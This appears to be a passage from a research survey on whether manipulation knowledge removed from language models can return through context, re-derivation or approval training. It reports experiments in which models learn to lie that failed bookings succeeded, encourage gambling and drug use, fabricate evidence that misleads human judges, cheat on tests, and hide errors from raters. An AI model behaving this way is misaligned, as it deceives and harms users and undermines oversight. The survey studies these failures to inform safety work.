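The request to reconsider is the most informative test because it gives no hint about the answer. The gradient difference version changed about a quarter of its answers, nearly all from wrong to right, for a recovery fraction of 54%. In Zephyr, the other model, the recovery fraction for the same method was only 19%. Pan and Wang suggest that a request to reconsider may trigger extra reasoning that gets around shallow suppression.

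After a wrong first answer, a model guessing at random would get the second choice right a third of the time, so a score of 67% does indicate surviving knowledge. But if first answers count too, guessing would score 50%, so the paper's overall scores of around 70% are only about 20 points above chance. The original model did worse on second choices than the gradient difference and NPO versions, probably because it had made mistakes only on questions it found hard.

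Earlier conversation restored much less knowledge. The original Llama also improved by seven points, so part of the gain in the unlearned versions may come from practice with the quiz. After unlearning with gradient difference, Llama gained about as much from a conversation about sociology as from one about biology. Zephyr gained more from multiple-choice questions on sociology than from open-ended questions on biology, which fits the earlier finding that having the same format matters more than having the same topic.

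RMU resisted all these tests, but it made the model fragile. After a conversation about biology, the RMU version of Llama scored 23% on a general knowledge test, down from 55%. After a conversation about sociology, it scored 61%. This might be tolerable for a model that rarely discusses biology. But if a support assistant had unlearned persuasion in the same way, the subject would come up in almost every conversation, and the assistant might then be unable to tell a customer when her parcel will arrive. Stronger versions of the other methods also reduced recovery, but the models became more likely to stick to their answers when users corrected them.

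### What an assistant reads at work

All of these experiments used facts, and most used quizzes. Persuasion knowledge can enter the context in more ways. For example, a shop might ask a browsing assistant to find out why customers cancel and draft replies that keep them. The assistant could open a sales manual within seconds, even if no one intended it to manipulate people. A developer could screen web pages before the assistant reads them. The screening model would check only the pages the assistant opens, so it could be larger and more thorough than a pretraining filter, but it would still have trouble telling consumer advice from sales technique.

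O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database for trusted users. A health service writing the antibiotics leaflet could then use the persuasion handbook, which the general assistant would be unable to retrieve.

Developers can't screen out the customer's own messages, however, because the assistant has to answer them. Suppose she writes that she has been worrying about the money for days and is tired of being passed between departments. Her message shows that she wants this to be over and that a confident answer will probably please her. It is uncertain how much such information would help the assistant manipulate her. Personalisation added little in the UK experiments, but those tried to change political opinions, which is probably harder than getting a thumbs-up.

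### From context to weights

A handbook can affect an assistant beyond a single conversation if the replies it shaped are used for training. Suppose the handbook tells agents to reassure customers before explaining a problem. The assistant takes this too far and tells a customer that a failed refund is on its way. The customer is relieved and presses thumbs-up. Approval training then makes that reply more likely, which puts some of the handbook's content into the weights. After enough such conversations, the assistant could behave as if it had read the handbook even if the shop deleted it.

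No published experiment appears to have tested this whole sequence with manipulation, so the mechanism is inferred from its parts. The step from context to weights has the most direct evidence, because developers do it deliberately. In self-distillation, one copy of a model sees extra text and acts as the teacher, while another sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the improvement when the extra text is gone. In its experiment, a model that learned from step-by-step criticism of its reasoning scored 16 points higher than one that learned from a right-or-wrong reward. A handbook might similarly teach a model more than ratings alone.

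Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the user's next message as the extra text. Let x be the conversation so far, yᵢ the i-th token of the model's reply and o the user's response. The training signal for each token is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of the reply) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of the reply)].

If seeing the user's response would have raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the user complains that the reply was too long, the unnecessary words get negative signals.

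One experiment used a four-billion-parameter model and a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95%. The trained model did at least as well as a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt, so training had put roughly the same information into the weights. The same model played both the user and the judge, so the result partly reflects that model's preferences.

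These were harmless preferences about style, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' responses could also reward evasive or misleading replies. The method cannot distinguish between the two cases. If the customer answered the false reassurance with "Thank goodness, I was so worried," training on her response would probably make the model more likely to give similar reassurance again.

The effect of further training depends largely on whether the context is still in the prompt during the training step. If the handbook stays in the prompt, the model may learn mainly to behave this way when it sees the handbook, whereas removing it means the model has to learn the behaviour without it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that generating answers under a prompt that encourages misbehaviour, then training on them without that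 prompt, strongly induces the misbehaviour.

This can happen even when every training answer is acceptable. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers prompted a model to write code that cheats on tests, but kept only 146 answers that did not cheat. Training the model on these answers with the prompt removed still made it cheat more. About half the answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, so training may have reinforced thinking about them. The effect varied between models, and cheating fell in two that already cheated often. But every model cheated more after this training than after training with the prompt left in. So deleting the manipulative replies from the shop's data might not be enough if the assistant wrote the rest with the handbook in view.

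A developer could easily drop the context by accident. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept only the last five messages of long conversations, which saves computation. Cutting a shop's data the same way could remove a document the assistant had read at the start.

The difference between prompts can also help the developer. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* has the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains it as though the prompt had permitted the misbehaviour. In one of the tests, this prevented models from becoming sycophantic. The shop could tell its assistant never to promise a refund without checking, collect ratings on the replies, and train on the rated replies with the ordinary handbook in the prompt instead. But it would have to suspect the false reassurance in advance to write an instruction against it.

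## Return by inference from related material that was kept

A model can also work out removed knowledge from what it still knows, a process called re-derivation. Suppose a developer removed every text about false urgency from the support assistant's training data. The assistant may still know that people hurry when they think they will miss something, and that a nearly empty shelf makes them think so. From those two facts it could work out that saying "only two left" would make a customer hurry. In relearning, new training data teaches the knowledge again or revives what unlearning had suppressed, whereas re-derivation needs only the material that the developer chose to keep. Even a never-taught model can therefore do it, and a perfect removal method would not prevent it.

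How much this matters depends on how hard the inference is. The experiments tested inferences ranging from two-step deductions about families to the reinvention of famous algorithms, but none removed persuasion knowledge.

### Deducing a removed fact

If a developer makes a model forget that Anna is Ben's mother, but the model still knows that Ben is Anna's son, the removal achieves very little. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give a two-step example in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A model that has forgotten that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross can infer this if it knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband.

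They define deep unlearning as removal that leaves no such route. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules, such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

Here K \ U is what remains, and Ω is the deductive closure, meaning the remaining facts plus everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. The developer can usually choose which facts to remove. For example, removing either the name of Wyatt's father or the name of Camila's husband is enough to hide Wyatt's parentage. A set of removed facts is minimal if putting any one of them back would make k deducible again. The recall score is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. The accuracy score is the share of all other facts that the model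 still knows.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 deduction rules, and taught them to four models of up to eight billion parameters. They then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. The methods easily removed the target fact itself, but struggled to remove enough related facts to prevent the model from deducing it. Each method was scored on recall, which is how much it removed of a minimal set of facts that must go to prevent the deduction, and on how many other facts the model kept. No method averaged 80% on both scores in any model. In the best result, the model kept 77% of the other facts when recall reached 80%, so it lost about 160 other facts in forgetting one. Fully preventing the deduction may require losing even more, since a single remaining fact from the minimal set can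 be enough to deduce the target.

Larger models did somewhat better, and newer work has tried models of about 30 billion parameters. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters and searched each model for chains of other facts that imply them. They compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus a minimum cut. Among the sets of supporting facts whose removal would break every chain, the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up.

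They scored forgetting from 0 to 1 by how far unlearning had broken or weakened the supporting chains. With NPO and a retain term, Gemma 4 scored 0.39 after unlearning the targets alone. Unlearning all the supporting facts raised the score to 0.999, but the model then gave its original answer to only 20% of questions about neighbouring facts, down from 93%. The minimum cut scored 0.58 and kept 84% of the neighbouring answers. Results were better on the other model, Qwen3.5, but the minimum cut's average score there fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

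Both studies measured whether the premises survived. A model might retain the premises without combining them, so the scores could overstate how much removed knowledge it would re-derive.

For persuasion, the premises are things an assistant needs for honest work. It has to know that people hate missing out to understand why a customer is upset that her concert tickets sold out. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also lists six routes, more than the family example suggests, including applying a general rule to a particular case, recognising the same thing under another name, and ruling out the alternatives. A model that has lost "loss aversion" could recover the idea under another name from everyday advice about not crying over what you never had.

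The way people write about persuasion also makes it harder to unlearn. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models invented facts in different forms before unlearning some of them. Unlearning was much harder when a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, and harder when the training text had stated the target in several wordings. It became easier when the facts to keep also came in several wordings. A negotiation guide will typically mix material to keep with material to forget, explaining on the same page how to listen well and how to exploit what you hear.

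### Reinventing famous algorithms

Persuasion techniques are more like inventions than family facts, since inventions rarely follow from two premises by a rule. The closest test of whether models can reinvent something is *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made three models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network.

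To unlearn an algorithm, the model was first trained to decline questions about it. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded an answer only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. The unlearned model then had to solve a programming problem that needed the algorithm, with a time limit too short for slower solutions. It could run code, submit answers and revise them after feedback from a copy of itself. It had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description in plain language.

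The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, all of them among the 12 rated easier on a programming site's difficulty scale. They recovered none of the six rated harder. A general hint helped only a little. With the step-by-step description, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma each had a recovery fraction of 84% and solved every problem at least once. So the unlearned models could use the algorithms when given a description, but mostly could not think of them unaided.

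Moore's voting method, which finds the item that fills more than half of a list, is the only one of the easier algorithms that no model recovered. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found it in 128 attempts without a hint, but succeeded every time with the step-by-step description. The better sales techniques may well also be trivial to apply but hard to come up with.

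These recovery rates probably overstate how much the models reinvented, because the unlearning was incomplete and some successes may have come from memory. Dijkstra's algorithm is a likely example. After unlearning, Gemma's answers to 26% of test questions still revealed something about it, and Gemma then recovered it in 88% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an approximate upper bound on invention. The bound applies only to the models tested, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Larger systems are more inventive, and the paper cites AlphaEvolve, which has found algorithms that beat the best human designs on some tasks.

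A second experiment stopped models from writing algorithms' names, without changing their weights. Across four models, including two of about 30 billion parameters, the success rate fell by 23 points on average. Blocking those words also slightly impaired general reasoning, which could account for some of the drop. The rest of the drop suggests that models often use a method's name to arrive at the method. If the same holds for persuasion, filtering out the textbook vocabulary might make the techniques somewhat harder to recover even where descriptions of them survive, because a model trained without the phrase "loss aversion" has one fewer way to retrieve the idea.

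Feedback on failed attempts made success more frequent but did not lead to the recovery of any additional algorithms. Most of the variety came from starting over. A model that began in the wrong direction tended to keep refining its first idea.

### Learning from scattered traces

A model can also infer something during training, when no single text contains it but many texts bear on it.

GPT-2's French is often cited here, although it is a borderline case. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages to see which skills it would learn without being taught them directly. The pages were in English, but Rathi and Radford recount that a few contained short runs of French. In one, a man says he is no genius and then adds, in French, that he is no imbecile either. With suitable prompts, the model showed some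 basic ability in French. This is partly a result of imperfect filtering, because the leftover phrases were in French. But nobody had written those phrases to teach the language, and the model had to learn it from fragments in unrelated documents.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the fragments as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and well-known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements named it. Models trained on Paris and four other disguised cities gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked which city it was. They could also use the answer, favouring the right local food over food from neighbouring countries. The researchers did not let the models reason in writing first, so nothing in the output would have alerted a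 developer reading it.

When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead, the model essentially failed. The inference seems to have happened during training, as the weights came to fit thousands of examples. Such inference is harder to screen for than a handbook in the prompt, because no document in the training data looks suspicious.

Another of their tasks resembles a shop's records more closely. The models saw only the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The models' stated probabilities were poor in absolute terms, but the researchers could still use them to tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. If one way of answering a cancellation request keeps 80% of customers and another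 keeps 70%, no single transcript would show the difference, but a company's archive holds far more than 122 transcripts. The inference would be harder than with coins, because staff choose their words to suit the customer, and a phrase may look effective only because they use it on people who were going to stay anyway.

A model may then be able to describe what it has learned. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, although their training examples only demonstrated it. An assistant trained on transcripts of skilful persuasion might similarly be able to explain the techniques that were removed.

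Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could do this in cases that matter for safety, where the hidden pattern is more complex and most of the training data is irrelevant to it. GPT-3.5 struggled to learn a mixture of two functions that had no names. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, and today's models are far more capable than either, so the 2024 assessment is less reassuring now.

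### From harmless persuasion to harmful topics

The experiments with algorithms and disguised cities provide little evidence about whether a model would use what it knows about honest persuasion to persuade dishonestly. A more relevant experiment is in *Emergent Persuasion*, where Chang, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 arguments for 56 uncontroversial claims. They had removed 280 deceptive arguments from the set, so the remaining ones were factual and harmless.

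The researchers then tested the model on 600 claims of six kinds. In each conversation, a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and the model's only instruction was to respond. A judge model recorded whether the reply was an attempt to persuade the user that the claim was true. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the original model on answers from a stereotypically evil character.

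| Kind of claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion data | After "evil" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and factual | 91% | 93% | 6% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% | 29% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% | 30% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The harmless data more than doubled the rate for conspiracy theories. For plainly harmful claims, such as that one should kidnap someone's relative, it produced a few attempts where there had been none. Pushing the model's internal activity towards an evil or sycophantic character, instead of changing its weights, had no consistent effect.

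The format of the training data may explain part of this. Each prompt was a claim and each reply argued for it, so the model may simply have learned to argue for any claim it is given. That would raise the rate for conspiracy theories without any new inclination to mislead. The lack of any increase for controversial claims is weak evidence against this explanation. The small increase for harmless factual claims is not, because the rate for those was already near its maximum. The measure also ignores replies that argue against the claim. Training on equal numbers of arguments for and against claims would distinguish this explanation from a new inclination to mislead.

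The study also used only one model and one dataset, had no human check on the judge, and counted attempts to persuade without measuring whether anyone would have changed their mind. Because it removed nothing from the model, its results concern the model's tendency to attempt persuasion, not whether it can re-derive removed knowledge. Still, the study suggests that a developer could not make a model safe by removing only the examples of harmful persuasion. The model started arguing for conspiracy theories after fine-tuning on a thousand decent arguments, with no examples of harmful persuasion among them.

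### Whether a good model of people contains manipulation

Nobody disputes that some manipulation is easy to re-derive. The disagreement is about how much.

On one view, any accurate model of people already contains knowledge of persuasion. Novels show con artists at work, psychology explains why their victims believed them, negotiation courses describe what pressure does to people, and banks publish guides to the phrases fraudsters use. A developer who removed everything manipulative people wrote would still have what other people wrote about them. Removing that as well would take away the knowledge an assistant needs to warn a retired man about a dangerous email, since understanding why a message is dangerous is most of what it takes to write one.

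A stronger version of this argument needs no texts about manipulation at all. A model that can predict how people react can use its predictions in reverse:

chosen reply = the reply a with the highest predicted probability of approval, given a and this customer.

The model would write several replies, predict how the customer would take each one, and send the one it expected to be most welcome. If that reply is the false reassurance, the model has manipulated the customer without knowing any manipulation techniques. The reward model in the UK experiments picked replies in much the same way, and its gains were modest even after training on tens of thousands of real conversations. Good predictions about persuasion therefore seem hard to make, and a filtered model would have to make them without that data.

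The opposing view is that effective persuasion techniques are hard to infer, since people took a long time to find them. People understand each other fairly well from childhood, yet psychologists described loss aversion only in the 1970s, and they needed experiments to do it. Reasonable guesses about persuasion are also often wrong. For example, moral reframing and deep canvassing are both based on sensible theories, but neither did well in the UK experiments.

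*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) similarly argues that scientific discoveries often come from bold guesses rather than straightforward deduction, and that false guesses vastly outnumber promising ones. A model that tried to reinvent the psychology of influence would produce plausible but false claims along with the real effects, and could not tell them apart without testing them on people.

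The date when psychologists described a persuasion technique is a poor guide to when people began using it. Market traders called out "last few!" long before anyone published a paper on scarcity, and a model learns from text that records what traders said as well as from the papers. It may also learn to persuade by trial and error, because approval training supplies people's reactions even when the model has read nothing about persuasion. Persuading people with relevant facts also requires little knowledge of psychology.

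The first view seems right about crude manipulation and the second about refined techniques. Crude techniques, such as false reassurance, invented deadlines, guilt and the support assistant's lie about the refund, are like the simple algorithms that came back in most attempts. A technique such as implementation intentions, which got more petition signatures than plain information did, looks more like Moore's voting method, which is easy to use from a description but hard to discover without one. A filter might keep a model from finding techniques like that for some time.

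### How to tell which view is right

The design of the algorithm study would also work for persuasion techniques. A developer would choose perhaps ten techniques with measured effects, train one model on data without them and an otherwise identical model on all the data, and ask both to write messages that get people to do something specific, such as return a form. As in the algorithm study, the filtered model would try first without hints, then with a general hint ("think about when and where the person will do it"), and then with a full description of the technique. If the techniques can be inferred from a good understanding of people, the two models should do about equally well without hints. If they are discoveries that such an understanding doesn't supply, the filtered model should catch up only when it gets the description.

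Persuasion would be harder to score than algorithms. A program can be run against tests with a time limit, but a persuasive message has to go to hundreds of people before anyone knows whether it works. It would also help to have readers check whether each message uses the technique, without knowing which model wrote it, since a filtered model might persuade equally well in some other way.

Comparing models of different sizes would provide further evidence. If models can infer how to manipulate people from general understanding, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink as models grow, because larger models are better at inference. Rathi and Radford found that the gap for medicine widened with size, at least up to the 1.8 billion parameters they tried, so those models were evidently not inferring medicine from the rest of the web. Persuasion could be different because much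 more of the remaining text is relevant to it. The developer could also remove fiction, negotiation guides and fraud warnings one at a time from the training data of small models to see which ones the models rely on.

A cheaper test could use models that already exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several trained only on old text, including a 7-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913 and a 13-billion-parameter one with a cutoff of 1930. Neither should have been trained on modern research on biases. A researcher could ask them to write to a magazine subscriber who is about to cancel, and count how often the letters emphasize what the subscriber would lose. If they do this as often as a model trained on a similar amount of modern text, the technique did not depend on the psychology that a filter would remove. The models might have learned it from old advertisements, though,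 so a positive result would show only that filtering out the research is not enough. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on a limited supply of old books may be bad at writing letters.

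## What training on human approval teaches about manipulation

Approval training can teach a model to manipulate people without showing it examples of manipulation, because it rewards any reply that raters like, including one they like only because they missed a flaw. Some manipulation may therefore require no persuasion knowledge. The evidence comes from models with very different amounts of knowledge about people, from a chatbot trained on general text to a robot arm that had never processed text. None of the experiments removed persuasion knowledge first.

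### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, using a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and the usual safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then used the updated model for the next round.

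There were four kinds of conversation. In therapy conversations, users described a habit such as gambling and wanted to hear that it was all right. In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and only the assistant could see the error. In advice conversations, users wondered whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate later replies higher. In political conversations, users liked replies that agreed with them.

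Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except for some in which users asked for advice. Within a few rounds of training it was manipulating users, and it got worse as training continued. It encouraged gamblers to keep gambling, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks when people asked for advice. When a booking failed, it said the booking had gone through, tried to talk the customer out of the trip, or asked for more details as if the booking hadn't failed. No opening message appeared twice, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising replies. A model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings. Training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

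Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail. The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to manipulate when ratings reward it, but it doesn't show how often real ratings reward manipulation.

The experiment also doesn't test removal, because Llama 3's persuasion knowledge was intact. Its safety training had only made it less likely to use that knowledge to harm people. Approval training brought back suppressed behaviour, much as ten steps of fine-tuning brought back deception in Tang and Khanna's experiment. A model without the knowledge might have learned the same behaviour more slowly or just as quickly.

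### Finding the users who reward manipulation

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. The model received notes about each user, and only those described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these people made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

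The choice of training examples may help explain why so few users were enough. Of 1,600 conversations, 32 would involve exploitable users, and the 100 with the highest ratings would count as positive examples. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together and harmful replies got the highest ratings, those 32 would make up about a third of the positive examples.

The model didn't need to understand gullibility to do this. In another test, half of the users were exploitable, and the model could identify them only from notes that they liked red, while the others liked blue. It learned to manipulate the users who liked red faster than it had learned to manipulate users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful with those users, so that it tried fewer harmful replies. If so, knowing that users were vulnerable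 made the model slower to learn to manipulate them.

This weakens the case for filtering out text about vulnerability, which had looked like the most promising target for a persuasion filter. A model trained without text about lonely or confused people could still learn that customers who write long messages at night are easy to reassure. It might also lack whatever made Llama 3 more careful with vulnerable people.

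In another version, nothing in the notes or the first message distinguished the two groups of users, so the model could tell them apart only by their responses. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The researchers also asked one trained model to reason in writing before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one conversation, a restaurant owner who had not taken methamphetamine for three days was afraid of falling asleep at work. The model reasoned that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and told him to take a small amount. When the notes described him as willing to think about how his addiction affected his family, the model urged him not to think about it. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who read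 it as a safety check would have found most of the harmful replies explained as good for the user.

### Safety examples and filters

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the manipulation. Even when they made up 75% of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in therapy conversations. The safety examples did improve its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given a developer false confidence. Even without those examples, the tests often showed no change when every user was exploitable, and when only 2% were, the trained model scored the same as the original.

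Filtering the conversations worked better. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to flag harmful conversations, then either dropped them or used them as thumbs-down examples. This often reduced manipulation, but none of the four versions worked best in every kind of conversation.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but training on the remaining borderline ones still produced a harmful model. Similarly, in the coding experiment, a model became more likely to cheat after training only on answers without cheating. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter missed much of the subtler manipulation, even though the researchers had shown it the booking errors and told it that hiding them from the user was deception.

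The filter also backfired in the booking conversations. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Customers will discover that a booking doesn't exist by the time they reach the airport, but they may never realize that the assistant mentioned bad weather in New York because it had received an error message.

### Wrong answers that people accept

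The users in those experiments were all simulated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes models better at misleading real people. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

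The training used automatic substitutes for human ratings. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

In the table, the last column counts only cases where the models before and after training were both wrong.

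| Task and source of reward | Increase in human approval | Human judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

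The models' answers barely became more correct, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward model, people judged the answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. People used the full three minutes for each question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become careless. The fault was in what the training rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong.

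After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up figures for the economic benefits, and its human judge cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt, but it passed every test its human judge wrote.

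The two models started with different kinds of knowledge. The question-answering model was Llama 2, with its persuasion knowledge intact, and the researchers had first trained it to imitate arguments that people wrote for a study of debate. In a debate, someone usually has to defend the wrong answer, so the model had probably seen people do this well. The programming model had learned to imitate correct programs, and no person judged its work during training. It became better at fooling people because its reward was based on checks much like the ones people used.

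### Raters who see only part of what happened

A model can mislead even unbiased raters if they can't see everything it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) begins with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater compares two logs of failed installations, one that shows the error and one that hides it. A rater who assumes that no error message means no error will prefer the second log, so training will teach the assistant to hide errors.

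They assume that raters judge a log by what probably happened. If a rater sees o, the score is

score(o) = sum over every possible event s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where B(s | o) is how likely the rater thinks s is after seeing o, and G(s) is how good s really is for the rater. Training then favours whatever leads raters to see a high-scoring o.

Suppose a completed refund is worth 10 to the shop's customer, a failed refund that the assistant reports is worth −2, and a failed refund that it hides is worth −4, because she loses a week. If the refund fails but the assistant says the money is on its way, and she thinks this is 90% likely to be true, the score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6. An honest report of the failure scores −2. Even a fairly suspicious customer can reward the lie, because it still scores −1.9 if she thinks it is only 15% likely to be true.

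Lang and colleagues prove that if training on human ratings produces anything other than the truly best behaviour, the model will make results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), accept a worse result to make a good impression (overjustification), or both. An assistant that overjustifies might send a customer four unnecessary confirmations after completing her refund. The proof assumes that ratings are unlimited and that what happens fully determines what the rater sees.

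The faults would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. A customer who knew that the assistant always promises a refund would learn nothing from the promise. But customers don't know this, and the assistant's behaviour changes with every round of training.

The raters in the proof choose sensibly given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues call an optimistic assumption.

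### A robot arm and a bargaining program

The clearest case of learning to mislead by trial and error is a simulated robot arm described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The arm was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method, a form of approval training. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A reward model gives the clips total scores r₁ and r₂ and predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

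exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability is 73%. About 900 choices were enough to teach another simulated robot to do backflips.

The network controlling the robot starts with random weights and receives no text, so the arm's behavior can't have come from knowledge of people or deception. The arm presumably reached the misleading position by chance, the raters liked it, and training made it more common. The reward model allowed for mistakes by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. This handles occasional slips, but not an error that raters make repeatedly because of the camera angle.

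Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new ratings throughout training helps stop a robot from exploiting errors in the reward model. New ratings wouldn't have helped with the robot arm, because the raters themselves were wrong. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth.

A bargaining program from the same year was trained on slightly more information about people. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on 5,808 written negotiations and no other text. In each negotiation, two people divided some books, hats and balls. They privately valued the items differently, but the whole collection was worth ten points to each person. The networks first learned to imitate these people, then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with the points they won as the reward. The strongest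 version also planned ahead by writing ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their programs showed interest in worthless items and later gave them up as if making a concession. In one negotiation, only the two hats had any value to the program, at five points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and it got all ten points. The people in the training data were generally honest, so the program had seen few examples of this trick. But the researchers don't report how often it happened or whether the imitator did it too. A simple habit of asking for nearly everything at the start can also look like this trick.

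The program did have some persuasion knowledge, because thousands of negotiations had taught it how people respond to offers, but this knowledge had gaps. People reached a deal with the imitator in 76.5% of negotiations, but with the strongest version in only 57.2%, because they often preferred to walk away from a stubborn partner. The simulated partner was more willing to give in. The program was also rewarded for points, and might have been less stubborn if it had needed its partners' approval.

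### Ratings from ChatGPT users

User feedback provided some of the reward used to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In a statement reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who is encouraged to quit a job can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good.

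In its fuller account, OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although the company has no evidence that it does so in general. Memory gives a model information about the person who will rate it. A model usually has no such information about a paid rater, so training can teach it to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Memory could serve the same purpose as the notes about favourite colours.

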